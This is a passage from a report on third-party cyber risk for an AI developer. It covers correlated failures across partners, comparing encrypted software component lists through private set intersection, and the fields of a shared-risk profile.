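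They probably overstate the contrast with other software. Ford described a similar interaction in ordinary cloud computing, in an example he called perhaps contrived. Every minute, one company moves work away from busy machines, while its cloud provider speeds up busy machines and slows down idle ones. Each rule is sensible, but together they can overcorrect until all the work swings back and forth between two machines and half the capacity is wasted. AI components are harder to predict, because nobody can read a model's errors from its specification.

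The invented developer's expected loss also changes if incidents at different partners make each other worse. A leak at the data vendor costs $40 million and misuse of the contractor's account costs $20 million. Suppose that together they would let outsiders reach an unreleased model, much as in the reported Mythos case, and cost $300 million, which is $240 million more than the two separate losses combined. If the two partners are independent, both incidents happen in 0.25% of years, which adds $0.6 million a year to the expected loss. With the shared program, both happen in 2.1% of years, which adds $5.0 million. The total expected loss therefore depends on what the partners share, and is $15.0 million with the shared program instead of $10.6 million.

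The work of testing for interactions grows quickly with the number of partners. Four partners make 6 pairs, but 50 make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. The developer can start with pairs that have access to the same valuable asset, such as the unreleased model or a customer's medical records.

### Comparing supplier lists without showing them

The developer needs its partners' component lists to draw the shared program on a graph. The partners have good reasons to refuse, since a list may reveal how their products work, which of their suppliers are cheap, and which old software an attacker could try to exploit.

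One option is for a body that everyone trusts to combine the assessments. Ford suggested an organisation like Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for safety, and Zhai mentions an insurance company or a non-profit agency. European financial supervisors already do this for banks under the law, but a private body would have to persuade organisations to join. Its copy of the lists would also be a target for theft.

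Lists also need to use the same name for the same item. The EU's register identifies companies by code, but software needs its own identifiers. Zhai identifies a software package by its standard name and version number. Comparing names both with and without the version is safer for a risk assessment. Two partners with different versions of LiteLLM would not match if the version were included, but both could have downloaded the malicious release in March if their systems updated automatically.

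Partners who trust nobody with their lists can compare them in encrypted form. Zhai's method relies on encryption that gives the same result in whichever order two parties apply it:

1. Both partners convert each component's name into a number with the same formula.
2. The compute provider encrypts its numbers with a secret key, shuffles them and sends them to the deployment partner, which encrypts and shuffles them again with its own key.
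3. The deployment partner's list goes through the same steps in the other direction.
4. Every item now carries both encryptions, so identical components have identical codes. The partners count the matches without being able to read each other's lists.

For example, suppose the agreed formula turns a component's name into 5. Each partner encrypts by raising the number to the power of its secret key and keeping the remainder after dividing by 23. If the keys are 3 and 7, the first partner turns 5 into 10 and the second turns 10 into 14. In the other order, 5 becomes 17 and then also 14. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long so that nobody can work backwards.

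The partners then divide the number of components they share by the total number of different components on the lists. In Zhai's test with four clouds running different storage software, this ratio ranged from 0.14 for the most independent pair to 0.51 for the least. The ratio is a weak measure of danger. Two partners with 50 components each and one in common score 1 ÷ 99, or about 0.01, and look almost perfectly independent. If the common component is the program in the example, they will still fail together about once in 50 years.

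A newer technique fits the problem better because it reveals which items match. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes a way for institutions such as hospitals to compare encrypted lists of internet addresses that have contacted them. An address that appears on enough lists probably belongs to an attacker. Each institution learns which addresses on its own list meet this threshold, and the organisation doing the matching learns only that such addresses exist.

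Four partners could do the same with lists of their software components and a threshold of three. This would reveal the program but keep secret any software that only one or two of them use. Their contracts would have to require them to tell the developer the result, because the method reveals an item only to the companies whose lists contain it.

Encryption does not stop partners from cheating. A partner that leaves components off its list looks more independent than it is, and one that adds hundreds of popular programs can learn which ones the others use. Zhai suggests that each partner digitally sign and keep the list it submitted so that an authorised inspector can later compare it with the partner's real systems. Occasional inspections would probably deter established companies, which have contracts to lose.

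### Three objections

The most serious objection is that nobody can draw a link they don't know about. Some links are also outside the partners' control. Zhai describes a storm in Dublin that disabled a local power source and its backup, taking Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds in the region offline for many hours. Comparing the two companies' software would not have revealed this link. A developer can allow for unknown links by keeping a beta factor for causes it has not found, in addition to the links it has drawn. It should avoid counting a known component in both places, because the NRC warns that overlapping groups overstate the risk.

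The table uses the same four partners at 5% each, with different guesses for β.

| β | At least one partner fails | All four fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.5% | 1 year in 160,000 |
| 0.01 | 18.4% | 1 year in 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 17.3% | 1 year in 200 |
| 0.2 | 16.1% | 1 year in 100 |
| 0.4 | 13.5% | 1 year in 50 |

This also answers part of the second objection, that the probabilities are guesses. They are guesses, and the Geneva Association lists the lack of meaningful historical loss data among the main difficulties in estimating cyber risk. But a rough guess is much better than leaving the shared cause out. A developer that guesses 0.1 when the true probability is 0.4 is wrong by a factor of four, while one that assumes independence is wrong by a factor of 3,200.

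Guesses are less safe as a basis for spending. The shared program costs the developer an expected $4 million a year if β is 0.4 and $1 million if it is 0.1. A fix that costs $500,000 a year is worth buying in both cases. Whether one that costs $3 million is worth buying depends on β, which nobody knows, so the developer should look for better evidence or a cheaper fix first. It should also write its estimates as ranges, because none of the inputs is precise enough to justify a figure like 13.5%.

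The last objection is that a finished profile, like the EU's joined file, would help an attacker, and would even show the estimated damage from each single failure. A developer can reduce this danger by giving the board the scenarios and losses without component names, showing each partner only the rows about itself, and limiting the full graph to a few security staff. It should also check that the system storing the profile does not depend on any of the components listed in it.

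These precautions make the profile less useful to honest readers as well. An engineer who notices a new use of the program may not know that the program is on the list. The developer could let staff check whether a component is listed, one at a time, without letting them download the whole list.

### The fields of a usable profile

Quinn and colleagues distinguish a risk register, which is a full inventory, from a risk profile, which lists only the most important risks in order of priority. The developer's profile should therefore leave out most suppliers. It needs a row for each cause that can harm two or more partners, each single failure that can stop something vital, and each pair of risks that is much worse together than apart.

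| Field | Entry for the shared program |
|---|---|
| Identifier, and the original rows it came from | P-01, from vendor row V-3, contractor row C-1, compute row K-4 and deployment row D-2 |
| What it could harm | Customers' access to the model; the unreleased model |
| Cause | Attackers publish a malicious version of the program |
| Standard name and versions | The package's name in the public index, and the versions each partner runs |
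| Who is exposed | All four partners; the developer's own systems do not use it |
| Whom to ask | The program's developers; the person at each partner who installs it |
| Evidence and its date | Lists signed by three partners in March; the contractor confirmed its use by telephone |
| Likelihood | 0.5% to 2% a year; an estimate by the developer's security staff |
| Loss | $200 million if all four partners have an incident; $240 million more if outsiders reach the unreleased model |
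| Smallest set of failures that cuts off customers | The program alone |
| How the developer would find out, and how soon | The compute provider must report within 24 hours; the other contracts set no deadline |
| Time to replace it | Two weeks at the compute provider; unknown elsewhere |
| Response and cost | Partners wait a day before installing new versions; the compute provider replaces the program; $500,000 a year |
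| Owner | The head of security, by name |
| Status and next check | Open; check again in June or when a partner changes its software |
| Who may read the row | Security staff and the chief risk officer; the board sees the loss and the response |

The evidence field should separate what the developer has checked from what a partner has only stated, and a partner's refusal to answer from a question nobody asked. Otherwise, a blank cell can look like evidence of low risk. Quinn and colleagues want the owner to be accountable for the risk and have the authority to manage it. For a shared program, that probably means somebody senior enough to change all four contracts, because the manager of any single partner could change only one.
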